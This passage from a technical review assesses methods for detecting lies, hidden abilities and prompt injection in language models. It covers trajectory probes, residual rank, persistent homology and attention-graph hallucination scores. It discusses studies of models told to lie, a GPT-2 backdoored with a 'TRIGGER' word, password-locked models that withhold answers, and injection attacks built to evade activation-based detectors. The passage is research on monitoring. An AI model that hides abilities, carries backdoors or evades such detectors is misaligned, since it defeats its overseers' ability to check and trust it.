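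On four question-answering datasets, where the true and false answers differed more in wording, the gap was less than 0.06, and in some cases an earlier classifier did better. This suggests that the main benefit comes from reading the words in the middle of a statement. *HD-NDEs* doesn't show that modelling a continuous path is necessary, because it didn't test a linear probe with attention pooling, which also reads every token. Reading every token could also have let a detector score well partly by picking up the word "not", if negations were more common in the false statements than in the true ones.

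### When honest and lying paths separate

A model told to lie might follow the same path as an honest one through the early layers and leave it later. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Representations in Motion*. At each layer, they calculated the difference between the model's mean activations for true and false statements, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, moved apart from around layer 9, and were almost opposite in later layers.

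Yang and colleagues describe this as a rotation, but two fixed directions could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model represents truth along u and its planned answer along w, at right angles to u. In the honest condition, the difference between true and false statements is t·u + a·w, where t and a are the strengths of the two signals. In the lying condition, the answer is reversed, so the difference is t·u − a·w. If u and w have length 1, the cosine between the two differences is

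(t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

The cosine is 0.8 when t = 3 and a = 1, 0 when the signals are equally strong, and −0.8 when t = 1 and a = 3. It changes sign because the model begins to represent its answer more strongly than the truth, while the directions u and w stay fixed. This is the same aliasing as in Jayabahu's secret-bit game, but across layers.

The same pattern appeared when the model agreed with a user's mistaken opinion and when it described an object's position from another person's point of view. The spatial task involves no deception, so the pattern is not specific to lying. When the researchers replaced the outputs of a few attention heads in the honest condition with those heads' average outputs from the lying condition, both the answers and the directions shifted towards lying. They conclude that the two effects have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lies.

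Yang and colleagues classified individual paths by projecting the activation at each layer onto three directions: true versus false, honest versus lying instructions, and successful versus failed lies. Logistic regression on these projections distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Every step is a weighted sum, so this is a linear probe that reads several layers rather than an alternative to linear probing. Yang and colleagues do not compare it with a probe on a single layer, so it is unclear how much the path adds to the accuracy.

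Part of the signal comes from the prompt. Whether the model lied successfully or tried and failed, its activations followed the same course along the direction separating honest from lying instructions. That direction therefore tracked the instruction rather than what the model did. Accuracy fell to 77% on instructions with new wording. Other prompts gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to, such as by having it play a salesperson on commission. A classifier trained on explicit instructions was 68% accurate on these prompts, and one trained on these prompts was 76% accurate on explicit instructions.

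True and false answers were harder to separate linearly on questions that the model usually got wrong by mistake, and in later layers they formed curves in a plot of the main directions of variation. This could indicate nonlinear structure, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether a nonlinear classifier would separate the answers better.

### Residual rank

If a model represents both the truth and a lie, its activations might vary along more directions than usual. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested this idea with a measure called residual rank. For each layer, the activations at all the tokens form a matrix with one row per token. The matrix has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much of it lies along successive perpendicular directions. Residual rank is the share left over after the eight largest:

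residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

If the eight largest values make up 84% of the total, the residual rank is 0.16. Nyoma averaged it over the layers.

The main experiment compared two fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. One gave correct answers unless the prompt contained the word "TRIGGER", when it gave wrong ones. The other had learned only the wrong answers, so Nyoma treats it as having no knowledge of the truth to hide. Both produced the same errors, but the model with the trigger had a residual rank 2.1 to 2.3 times higher.

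The extra trigger word is a serious confound. Residual rank is always 0 for prompts of eight tokens or fewer and can rise quickly beyond that. If every token contributed equally, a prompt of n tokens would have a residual rank of 1 − 8/n, so going from 10 tokens to 12 would raise it from 0.20 to 0.33. In GPT-2 small, the triggered lies had a residual rank of 0.165, compared with 0.076 for the same model's honest answers and 0.077 for the other model's wrong answers. Only the triggered lies included the extra word, so the difference could come from that word rather than from hidden knowledge.

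Nyoma also tested ordinary chat models without fine-tuning them. Role-play instructions to lie raised residual rank by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, and the lie had the higher rank for every question. The role-play prompts were longer than the honest ones, so for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens until the lengths matched. The ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.33, but the lie still had the higher rank on all 20 questions. Prompt length alone therefore doesn't explain the result for this model. However, the repeated filler adds little variety, so the richer content of the role-play instructions could still contribute.

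Nyoma acknowledges that uncertainty is another confound. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, genuine mistakes also had a higher residual rank than correct answers (0.208 versus 0.176). Lies and genuine mistakes overlapped less in larger models. On Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, every lie scored higher than every genuine mistake.

In Nyoma's own results, a linear probe did so well that residual rank could hardly improve on it. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) had an AUROC of 1.0 on each of the other two. Nyoma cautions that all the lies used the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so the probe might have learned to recognise the template. A further test changed the template from role-play to a bluffing game, or the reverse. Linear probes that used each activation's similarity to 48 neutral prompts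 as input then had an average AUROC of 0.87 within the same model family. The template therefore doesn't fully explain the probes' accuracy, but it probably contributed to the perfect score.

Residual rank has the advantage of needing no labelled lies. Given an honest answer and a lie to the same question, it classifies the answer with the higher value as the lie. But a monitor rarely has such a pair, and without one, uncertainty becomes a confound.

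### Between two deceptive states

Another way to study the shape of deception is to move between two activations that lead to a deceptive answer and see whether the answer survives. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models moral dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work. After the model had reasoned about a dilemma, they recorded its last-layer activation just before it named an option. They then paired activations that led to the same kind of choice and the same letter, and moved from one to the other along an arc:

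h(s) = [sin((1 − s)Ω)·h₀ + sin(sΩ)·h₁] / sin Ω

Here Ω is the angle between the two activations, and s runs from 0 to 1. A path survived if the probability of the chosen letter stayed above 0.5 throughout.

On Gemma-3-12B, all 192 paths between honest choices survived, but 31 of the 192 between deceptive choices did not. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive choices occupy either narrower regions with holes between them or disconnected regions. On Qwen-3-4B, every path survived. When the researchers added strong random noise, 90% of the honest paths and 85% of the deceptive ones survived, a difference that could be due to chance.

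The model's final step limits what the broken paths can mean. This step gives each possible word a linear score and turns the scores into probabilities. If one letter has more than half the probability at two activations entering this step, it also has more than half at every point on the straight line or arc between them. A hole in the deceptive region can therefore appear only if the activations pass through further nonlinear computation before this step. Otherwise, a broken path means that the model was less sure of that choice at one end, where its probability was already below 0.5.

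Uncertainty could also explain other results. The models favoured honesty in about 80% of the dilemmas even without reasoning, and their deceptive choices changed more often than their honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma or sampled a new answer. A model that leans towards honesty may choose deception mainly when the decision is close, and close decisions are easy to reverse. Yuan and colleagues didn't use their measure to detect deception or compare it with a linear probe. The models also stated the deceptive recommendation openly, so there was no hidden answer to recover.

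## What does persistent homology find in a cloud of activations?

Persistent homology joins nearby points at growing distances and records which clusters, loops and cavities appear and vanish. On six models, statistics from this method perfectly distinguished batches of ordinary prompts from batches containing a hidden attack. But linear classifiers were nearly as accurate on single prompts, and the most important statistic largely measures how spread out the activations are. A search of work up to December 2026 found no study that applied the method to activations labelled for truth or belief and compared it with a linear probe.

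### From distances to a barcode

The method starts from a point cloud, such as the last-token activations of 1,000 prompts at one layer, and uses only the distances between the points. At a chosen scale ε, it draws an edge between any two points no more than ε apart. Three points with edges between all of them get a filled triangle, four get a solid tetrahedron, and larger groups get the higher-dimensional equivalent. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex. Raising ε only adds pieces, so each cluster or hole appears at one scale (its birth) and vanishes at another (its death).

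Take the four corners of a square with sides of length 1. Its diagonals have length √2, or about 1.41.

| Scale ε | Edges and triangles | Clusters | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | 4 | 0 |
| From 1 to just below √2 | The four sides | 1 | 1 |
| √2 and above | Sides, diagonals and all triangles | 1 | 0 |

Each corner starts as its own cluster. At ε = 1 the sides connect all the corners, so three of the four clusters merge into the remaining one. The sides also enclose a hole, which lasts until the triangles fill it at √2. The barcode therefore has three cluster bars from 0 to 1, one cluster bar that never ends, and one loop bar from 1 to √2.

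A computer checks for holes by adding up boundaries so that anything appearing twice cancels. The boundary of an edge is its two endpoints, and the boundary of a triangle is its three sides. The four sides of the square form a closed loop because each corner is an endpoint of exactly two sides and so cancels. A closed loop surrounds a hole unless it is the boundary of some set of triangles. Below √2 there are no triangles, so the loop surrounds a hole. At √2, two triangles that share a diagonal fill the hole, because the diagonal appears twice and cancels, leaving the four sides as their combined boundary.

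The same calculation works in higher dimensions. *Hidden Holes* (2024), which treats the activations for a single sentence as a point cloud, gives the standard examples of a sphere and the surface of a doughnut. Both have one connected piece and one cavity, but the sphere has no independent loops and the doughnut's surface has two. Studies of language models usually don't look for cavities or higher-dimensional holes.

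Papers also differ in how they define the scale. *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020) joins points up to 2ε apart, so the square's loop would appear at ε = 0.5 and disappear at about 0.71.

*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the finite cluster bars end at the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of edges that connects all the points. The total length of these bars is therefore the length of the tree. For the square, any three sides form the tree, so the total is 3.

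A classifier needs a fixed list of numbers, but the number of bars varies from cloud to cloud. Researchers therefore summarise each barcode with statistics such as the number of loops, the average death of the cluster bars and the persistent entropy:

E = −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i = (length of bar i) / (total length of all bars)

Entropy is highest when all the bars have the same length. The square's three finite cluster bars have an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10, which is the maximum for three bars. Its single loop has an entropy of 0.

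### What a barcode cannot detect

Shifting a whole cloud doesn't change the distances within it, so its barcode stays the same. Comparing two classes' barcodes therefore can't detect the difference between the class averages, which the mean-difference probe uses. In the invented example with three topics, the true statements' activations were the false ones shifted by (3, 0). Each class on its own has two finite cluster bars ending at 2.83 and no loops, although a linear probe can classify all six statements correctly.

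Putting both classes in one cloud can reveal a gap between them, but only if it is wider than the gaps within each class. In the example it isn't. The closest points are a true statement on one topic and a false one on another, 2.24 apart, so the first clusters to form mix true statements with false ones.

Even a clear split may have nothing to do with the property of interest. Nguyen and colleagues took pairs of activations for the same question, one with an answer that fits a personality trait and one with an answer that doesn't, and made a cloud from the differences. Cutting the longest edge of the spanning tree divided each cloud of 700 differences into equal halves, and the halves were the same at all 32 layers of the model. They corresponded to whether the fitting answer was "Yes" or "No", which depended only on the question's wording. Contrast-consistent search failed in a similar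 way when it separated "Banana" from "Shed".

Barcodes can also reveal differences that no linear probe can use. Suppose one class consists of 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and the other of 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 3 with the same centre. The two classes have the same average, and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. The small circle has 11 finite cluster bars that end at 0.52 and a loop bar from 0.52 to 1.73. The large circle has 11 finite cluster bars that end at 1.55 and a loop bar from 1.55 to 5.20.

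However, the second barcode is the first with every number multiplied by three, so the two differ only in scale. A quadratic probe can also classify each point from its squared distance to the centre, whereas the barcodes describe each group only as a whole.

Rotating a cloud doesn't change its distances either, so persistent homology can't distinguish the two classes in the exclusive-or pattern. The positive examples lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negative ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A quarter turn maps one pair onto the other, so both pairs have the same barcode, with one finite cluster bar ending at 2.83.

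| Two classes | Best linear probe (AUROC) | Best quadratic probe (AUROC) | Barcodes of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three topics, with true statements shifted from false ones | 1 | 1 | Identical |
| Circles of radius 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 1 | Different |
| Exclusive-or pattern | 0.5 | 1 | Identical |

Persistent homology discards the information that linear probes use and keeps information about size and shape, so it is not a more powerful version of a linear probe. It would suit the circle of weekdays, whose seven evenly spaced points form a loop that persists from a distance scale of 0.87 to 1.95 if the radius is 1. There is no comparable reason to expect a loop for a yes-no label such as truth.

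### Fewer and larger features under attack

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* that persistent homology can capture relationships between activations that linear methods overlook. They studied six instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters: two Phi-3 models, two Llama 3 models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral-8x7B.

The main data came from TaskTracker, a collection of more than 62,000 prompts that each combine a user's request with retrieved text. In the "poisoned" prompts, the retrieved text contains hidden instructions meant to divert the model to another task. The "clean" prompts contain no such instructions.

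Computing one barcode for the whole collection would take too much computing power, so Fay and colleagues sampled from it. At each of five layers, they drew 64 batches of 4,096 last-token activations from the clean prompts and another 64 from the poisoned ones. They reduced each batch's barcode to 41 statistics. Thirty-five were the mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation, median and two quartiles of the cluster bars' deaths and of the loop bars' births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios. The other six were the number, total length and entropy of the bars, computed separately for clusters and loops.

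Many of these statistics are correlated, so Fay and colleagues removed strongly correlated ones before training a logistic regression classifier. This left four to nine statistics at each layer of Mistral 7B. On held-out batches, the classifier was 100% accurate at every layer they tested in all six models.

Fay and colleagues call the pattern behind this result topological compression. Poisoned batches tended to have fewer loops, which appeared at larger scales and lasted longer. Their clusters also merged at larger distances. The name is slightly confusing because the poisoned activations were more spread out. "Compression" refers to the smaller number of features.

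The average death of the cluster bars was higher for poisoned batches in all six models, but the other parts of the pattern had exceptions. The difference in the number of loops was positive at some layers of Llama 3 70B and negative at others, and it reversed at the last layer of Phi3-mini. In Mixtral, the loops lasted longer except at the last layer.

At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, clean batches had about 155 more loops than poisoned ones. On average, loops in poisoned batches appeared at a scale 0.238 larger and vanished at a scale 0.242 larger, so they lasted only about 0.005 longer. Enlarging the whole cloud would also make loops appear and vanish at larger scales, but it would not change the number of loops. The lower number of loops in poisoned batches is therefore better evidence that the cloud changed shape as well as size.

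Poisoned prompts also contain extra text, much of it taken from safety benchmarks. A more varied or unusual mix of topics could change the shape of the cloud even if the model ignored the instructions.

### Models that hide an ability

The second experiment by Fay and colleagues is closer to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 3,347 synthetic questions so that the models gave correct answers when the prompt contained a password and wrong ones when it didn't. They had first removed any questions that the original models couldn't answer, so the wrong answers were not due to missing knowledge.

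The barcode statistics again distinguished the two conditions perfectly, but the pattern was less consistent. In Llama 3 8B, loops appeared at larger scales when the model was withholding its knowledge. In Mistral 7B, the same held at the first two layers tested but not at the other three. At the last layer, loops appeared at a scale larger by 14.6 when the model was answering correctly, so a detector that treated larger features as a sign that something was wrong would have failed there.

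The two conditions also differ in their text, because only one set of prompts contains the password. A classifier could succeed by detecting the password's effect on the activations. Whether or not it does, it would show only that the model was in a different state, without recovering the answer the model was withholding.

Fay and colleagues also tested the pattern on another collection of attacks, some designed to evade a detector based on activations. They compared a set of these with clean prompts at layer 16 of Mistral 7B. The number of loops fell from 12 in the clean cloud to 4 in the attack cloud, and their median birth rose from 69 to 85. But the average death of the cluster bars, the leading statistic in the main experiment, fell from 55.4 to 51.7. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few very close points and note that the median rose from 56.1 to 58.9. The attack cloud also had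 fewer distinct points, with 50 cluster bars compared with 64 in the clean cloud, and that alone could account for some of the missing loops.

### Batches and single prompts

Fay and colleagues compared the barcode statistics with linear discriminant analysis, a linear support vector machine and logistic regression. They trained and tested these three linear classifiers on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned activations from Mistral 7B. Linear discriminant analysis finds the direction that best separates the class averages relative to the spread within each class.

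| Layer | Linear discriminant, one activation | Linear support vector machine, one activation | Logistic regression, one activation | Barcode statistics, 4,096 activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 16, 24 and 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fay and colleagues conclude that the barcode statistics generally outperform the linear methods, particularly in early layers. But the topological classifier had a much easier task, because it classified 4,096 prompts at once, all from the same class, while the linear classifiers classified one prompt at a time.

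Averaging scores makes the classes much easier to separate. Suppose a score is, on average, half a standard deviation higher for poisoned prompts. Averaging n independent scores from the same class divides their standard deviation by √n but leaves the difference between the class means unchanged. For n = 4,096, √n is 64, so the separation grows from 0.5 to 32 standard deviations.

| Prompts averaged | Separation in standard deviations | Accuracy with a cutoff halfway between the classes |
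|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 16 | 2 | 84% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 4,096 | 32 | Effectively 100% |

The accuracies assume that the scores follow a bell curve. The mean death of the cluster bars is an average over thousands of bars, so it becomes more stable in much the same way as an average of separate scores, though a barcode statistic isn't exactly that. In the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B, Fay and colleagues got perfect classification even with batches of 100. A fair comparison would average a linear probe's scores over the same batches. These linear classifiers are accurate enough on single prompts that averaging their scores would almost certainly give perfect classification too.

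The batches weren't independent either. Each class needed 262,144 activations to fill 64 batches of 4,096, but the collection has only about 62,000 prompts in total. The average prompt must therefore appear in at least four batches of its class, and test batches must share prompts with training batches. The perfect score shows that these two collections differ, but it is weaker evidence about new prompts from another source.

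A safety monitor would also rarely have suitable batches, because somebody would have to know that thousands of prompts were either all clean or all poisoned. A single poisoned prompt among 4,095 clean ones adds one point to the cloud and would hardly affect its statistics.

Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes can separate the two classes with high accuracy, and say they mainly want to explain how the classes differ. The experiment supports this more modest use. Shifting the average activation doesn't change a barcode, so the two classes must also differ in spread or shape.

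They also developed a version that produces a barcode for each prompt. It plots each entry of the activations as a point, with the entry's value at one layer as the horizontal coordinate and its value at another layer as the vertical one. Mistral's activations have 4,096 entries, so each prompt gives a cloud of 4,096 points. Most entries change little between consecutive layers, so most points lie near a diagonal line, and loops form around the points that are farther from it.

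In Mistral 7B, clean prompts had the greater total loop length in early layers, and poisoned prompts overtook them around layer 12. In Llama 3 8B this happened at about layer 15, and in Phi-3 it never happened. Shuffling the entries removed the effect, so it depends on which entries change together. Fay and colleagues compared averages over 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts, but they did not report accuracy for classifying single prompts this way.

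### Shape or spread?

The average death of the cluster bars ranked first among the statistics at every layer of Mistral 7B. This average equals the length of the cloud's minimum spanning tree divided by the tree's number of edges. It doubles when all the distances in the cloud double, so it largely measures spread, which researchers can measure without topology.

In another part of the study, Fay and colleagues calculated the average cosine distance between activation differences, which depends on the angles between them. This distance was higher for poisoned prompts in the deeper layers of most models. But their table of baselines has no classifier based on spread alone, so it is unclear how much of the perfect accuracy required a barcode.

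Nguyen and colleagues prove that the length of the spanning tree and linear separability can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the class averages stay fixed while the variation within each class grows by a factor σ. The total length of the cluster bars is then proportional to σ, while a standard measure of linear separability is

D = B / (B + σ²W)

where B measures the variation between the classes along the steering direction and W the variation within them. If B and W are both 1, raising σ from 1 to 2 doubles the length of the cluster bars and lowers D from 0.5 to 0.2. A large topological statistic can therefore mean that the classes have become harder to separate linearly.

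Nguyen and colleagues used this to choose which layers to steer. They picked the layers where the cloud of differences between paired activations had the longest spanning tree, and compared this with LayerNavigator, a method that relies partly on linear separability. They tested five models, steering one, two or three layers at once. Their main version did better than LayerNavigator in seven of the 15 comparisons, worse in seven and equally well in one. A version that first rescaled every difference to the same length did better in ten and worse in four. The tasks involved personality traits, so the results don't show that cluster bars help to find truth.

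### Topology during fine-tuning

The shape of a cloud might reveal changes during training that a model's answers do not. To test this, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on examples of helpful replies, harmless replies or a mixture. At regular intervals they recorded last-token activations for a fixed set of prompts, and each cloud contained the activations from 250 prompts. They summarised each cloud's barcode with a similar set of 41 statistics.

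They measured the rate of change with the Wasserstein distance between successive barcodes. This distance matches the bars of one barcode with those of the next and adds up how far their ends have to move, with a penalty for unmatched bars. The loops changed most near the start of training and then settled. In Gemma-3-1B, for example, the change peaked around step 20.

Malhotra and colleagues compared the concentration of change in the first third of training with what they would see if the same snapshots came in random order. It was significantly greater in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data. But the burst did not depend on what the models were learning. In the three models that the researchers retrained with different random seeds, the helpful, harmless and mixed runs were indistinguishable during the burst. Differences appeared only later in training, where the researchers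 had just one run for each type of data, so they couldn't compare these differences with ordinary variation between runs.

Three simpler measures also rose during the initial burst: the movement of the cloud's average, its total variance and the mean distance between its points. They soon returned to baseline, while the loops kept changing. This is some of the better evidence that barcodes contain information beyond position and spread, although it doesn't show what the continuing changes mean.

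Much of a barcode may still be noise. Malhotra and colleagues drew random points from a multidimensional bell curve, which has no structure, and found about 238 loops. The cluster bars of this random cloud had an entropy of about 5.07, close to the values for the fine-tuned models. The researchers computed each barcode from 160 points, which give 159 finite cluster bars and a maximum entropy of ln 159, also about 5.07. The random cloud's bars were therefore almost equal in length, as expected in a space with so many dimensions. Without such a comparison, a large number of loops or a high entropy is not evidence of structure.

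Malhotra and colleagues drew 64 overlapping samples from each cloud and found that treating them as independent greatly exaggerated the statistical significance of the differences. They therefore averaged the samples and treated each cloud as one observation. The same problem affects the earlier study by Fay and colleagues, which shares an author with this one.

In the three models without previous instruction tuning, refusals of harmful requests stayed at about 2 to 3% while the topology changed. The change in next-token probabilities, a finer measure, did show the burst. In the three models for which the researchers compared the timing, this measure peaked at the same snapshot as the topology or one snapshot later. The barcodes therefore revealed changes that did not appear in the refusal rates, but most of them also appeared in the output probabilities.

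### Following a loop from layer to layer

An ordinary barcode describes one layer. Zigzag persistence instead tracks whether the same cluster or loop survives from one layer to the next. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to prompts by joining each activation to its k nearest neighbours at every layer and filling in the triangles. Edges can disappear between layers as well as appear, so the method compares each pair of neighbouring layers through the part they share:

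K₁ ⊇ (K₁ ∩ K₂) ⊆ K₂ ⊇ (K₂ ∩ K₃) ⊆ K₃ …

where K₁ is the complex at layer 1, and so on. The ends of a bar are now layers instead of distances. If four prompts form a loop that appears at layer 5 and survives until layer 9, for example, the loop has a bar from 5 to 9.

Activations tend to grow through the layers. Using neighbours instead of distances avoids this problem but discards other information. When k, the number of neighbours, was about 6 or more, all the activations usually formed one connected piece, so the clusters gave no information. One variant addresses this by removing edges shorter than a chosen length, which leaves the longer-range connections.

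The study used the surviving features to measure how similar layers are and to decide which to remove from a model. Its prompts had no truth labels, so it shows how the arrangement of prompts changes with depth but not whether true and false statements take different paths through the layers. *HalluZig* (2026) uses zigzag persistence to detect hallucinations.

### Ambiguous questions, the nearest case to truth

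None of these studies used truth as a label. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) doesn't provide the missing test either, because it computes barcodes from embeddings of the steps in a model's written reasoning and compares them with simpler graph measures.

The closest work concerns questions with no single correct answer because they are ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the activations for all the tokens of one question as a point cloud, which gives each question its own barcode and requires no batches. They reduced the barcode to seven numbers, three for clusters and four for loops, and trained logistic regression on these to predict whether the question was ambiguous.

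On AmbigQA, a set of real questions, the topological method had an average macro-F1 of 78.6% across eight models. Macro-F1 is the average across classes of a score that penalises both false alarms and misses. A probe that read seven individual entries of the activations averaged 75.5%, though it outperformed the topological method on three of the eight models. On a harder task with nine categories, the topological method averaged 39.4% and the probe 36.6%.

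Jiang and colleagues chose seven entries to match the seven topological numbers, so both methods have the same number of inputs. But an activation has thousands of entries, and the study doesn't include a linear probe on all of them, which might do much better.

The topological numbers may also reflect the length of the question. One of them is the five longest bars' share of the total cluster-bar length. If all the bars were equally long, this share would be 5/9, or 56%, for a question of 10 tokens and 5/19, or 26%, for one of 20. The topological method's scores also varied little across the eight models, from 78.0% to 79.3%, while the probe's ranged from 66.5% to 83.6%. That would make sense if the barcodes mainly reflected the text of the question, which is the same for every model, rather than what each model computed about it.

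## Can topology flag a single answer as unsupported?

Barcodes of whole batches do little to show whether one answer is reliable, so several methods compute a topological score for a single response, mostly from the model's attention weights. The most thoroughly tested, TOHA, separates unsupported from supported answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.96 on two collections of short answers, but only 0.56 to 0.76 on longer answers and summaries. These scores mainly measure whether an answer draws on the text in the prompt, not whether the model internally represents the answer as true.

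### Turning attention into a graph

Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues designed TOHA for retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt (*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, 2025). Here, a hallucination is an answer that those documents don't support.

In an attention head's matrix, the weight w in row i and column j measures how strongly token i attends to token j. Weights lie between 0 and 1, and each row adds up to 1. Tokens never attend to later ones, so each pair of tokens has only one usable weight. TOHA turns the matrix into a graph by making each token a node and joining each pair with an edge of length 1 − w, so stronger attention gives a shorter edge.

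TOHA then sets the distances between prompt tokens to 0 and computes the cluster bars of the whole graph. The divergence is the total length of these bars.

This total equals the length of the shortest forest that attaches every response token to the prompt. For any point cloud, the lengths of the finite cluster bars add up to the length of the minimum spanning tree. Here, that tree can connect all the prompt tokens with zero-length edges. The remaining edges, one for each response token, link the response to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. No shorter set of links can attach every response token, because adding the zero-length prompt edges to it would give a spanning tree shorter than the minimum.

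Here is an invented example with two prompt tokens (p₁ and p₂) and two response tokens (r₁ and r₂). Any attention not in the table goes from a response token to itself.

| Pair | Grounded: weight | Grounded: distance | Ungrounded: weight | Ungrounded: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ and p₁ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| r₁ and p₂ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| r₂ and p₁ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| r₂ and p₂ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
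| r₂ and r₁ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the grounded answer, r₁ joins the prompt at 0.2 and r₂ joins at 0.3, so the divergence is 0.5. In the ungrounded answer, r₂ joins r₁ at 0.4 and the pair joins the prompt at 0.8, so the divergence is 1.2. TOHA divides the divergence by the number of response tokens, here two, so the scores are 0.25 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The forest is shorter when attention is concentrated on single tokens, which is not quite the same as reliance on the prompt. A response token that spreads its attention evenly over 20 prompt tokens is 0.95 away from each of them, even though it attends to nothing else. Now suppose that the largest weight the first of ten response tokens gives any prompt token is 0.1, and that each later token gives 0.9 to the token before it. The forest has a length of 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, or 0.18 per token, which is lower than in the grounded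 example.

### Choosing heads and testing the score

TOHA scores an answer by its average divergence over a few heads, which it selects using a small labelled set, usually 100 examples. It ranks the heads by the difference in average divergence between hallucinated and grounded answers in this set. It then keeps the top heads, up to ten, choosing the number that gives the best AUROC on the same set. The method therefore needs labels, although Bazarova and colleagues call it training-free.

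The tests covered five models and five datasets: MS MARCO (questions about web passages), CNN/DM (news summaries), CoQA (conversational questions), SQuAD (reading comprehension) and XSum (one-sentence summaries). The table gives the AUROCs, with a linear probe in the last row for comparison.

| Method and model | MS MARCO | CNN/DM | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOHA, Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
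| TOHA, LLaMA-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| TOHA, LLaMA-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| TOHA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | – | – | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| TOHA, Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Linear probe, LLaMA-2-13B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The labels may explain part of the gap between datasets. On CoQA and SQuAD, an answer counted as grounded if it matched the reference exactly, and as hallucinated if it had little overlap with the reference and GPT-4o confirmed the error. This labelling leaves out the difficult cases in between and favours a method that detects copying. On the other three datasets, people or GPT-4o judged whole responses.

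An unsupported name also raises the average distance less in a longer answer. If it raises one token's distance from 0.2 to 0.9, the average rises by 0.14 in a five-token answer but by only 0.007 in a 100-token summary. Bazarova and colleagues likewise attribute the weaker results on long responses to the small share of hallucinated tokens.

Their eight main baselines were:

- perplexity and maximum entropy, which measure uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions
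- semantic entropy, EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT, which compare several sampled answers
- HaloScope, ReDeEP and LLM-Check, which use the model's internal states.

TOHA had the best average rank, but not the best score in every test. Maximum entropy tied with it on CNN/DM for Mistral-7B and beat it on XSum, 0.71 to 0.66. On CoQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.91 with one extra sample and 0.95 with 20, compared with TOHA's 0.84.

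None of the eight is a supervised linear probe. The probe in the table comes from a separate comparison on one model, where it also had 100 labelled examples. TOHA beat the probe on all five datasets, although only by 0.01 on CNN/DM. This is evidence that TOHA makes better use of scarce labels, but having so few labels puts the probe at a disadvantage, because it has thousands of weights to fit and TOHA only has to pick a few heads. A mean-difference probe, which Cho and colleagues found needs few labels, would have been a stronger baseline. The comparison also doesn't show how a probe trained on thousands of examples would do.

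### What the chosen heads do

Many of the heads that TOHA selects are copying heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. When there is no match, they attend to the first token. Bazarova and colleagues often observed strong attention to the first token in hallucinated answers. This is slightly puzzling because the first token is part of the prompt, so under the formula, strong attention to it shortens the forest and lowers the score. The score can rise only if this attention is weaker than the attention the head would give to a matching word.

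People can identify copying heads without labelled hallucinations. For LLaMA-2-7B, averaging the divergence over the top four heads gave AUROCs of 0.89 on CoQA and 0.62 on MS MARCO, close to the full method. For Mistral-7B, the AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.66, about 0.1 lower than with labels.

Copying is useful in many tasks, so the same heads should work on different datasets. Four heads in Mistral-7B and three in LLaMA-2-7B did separate hallucinated from grounded answers across several datasets. Bazarova and colleagues also selected heads on one dataset and tested them on another, and found no statistically significant drop in performance on CNN/DM or XSum. But each setting had only five runs, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.05, so the significance test could easily have missed a real drop. Mistral's scores on these datasets were also already low.

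TOHA is fast because it doesn't generate extra answers. On 16 examples from MS MARCO, it took about a seventh as long as SelfCheckGPT with a single extra answer.

### Is the topology necessary?

Bazarova and colleagues tested whether a simpler measure would work as well as the forest divergence. They kept their method of selecting heads but replaced the divergence with the share of attention that goes to the response rather than the prompt. The divergence did better on both models and both datasets they tried, for example scoring 0.90 against 0.76 on CoQA with LLaMA-2-7B.

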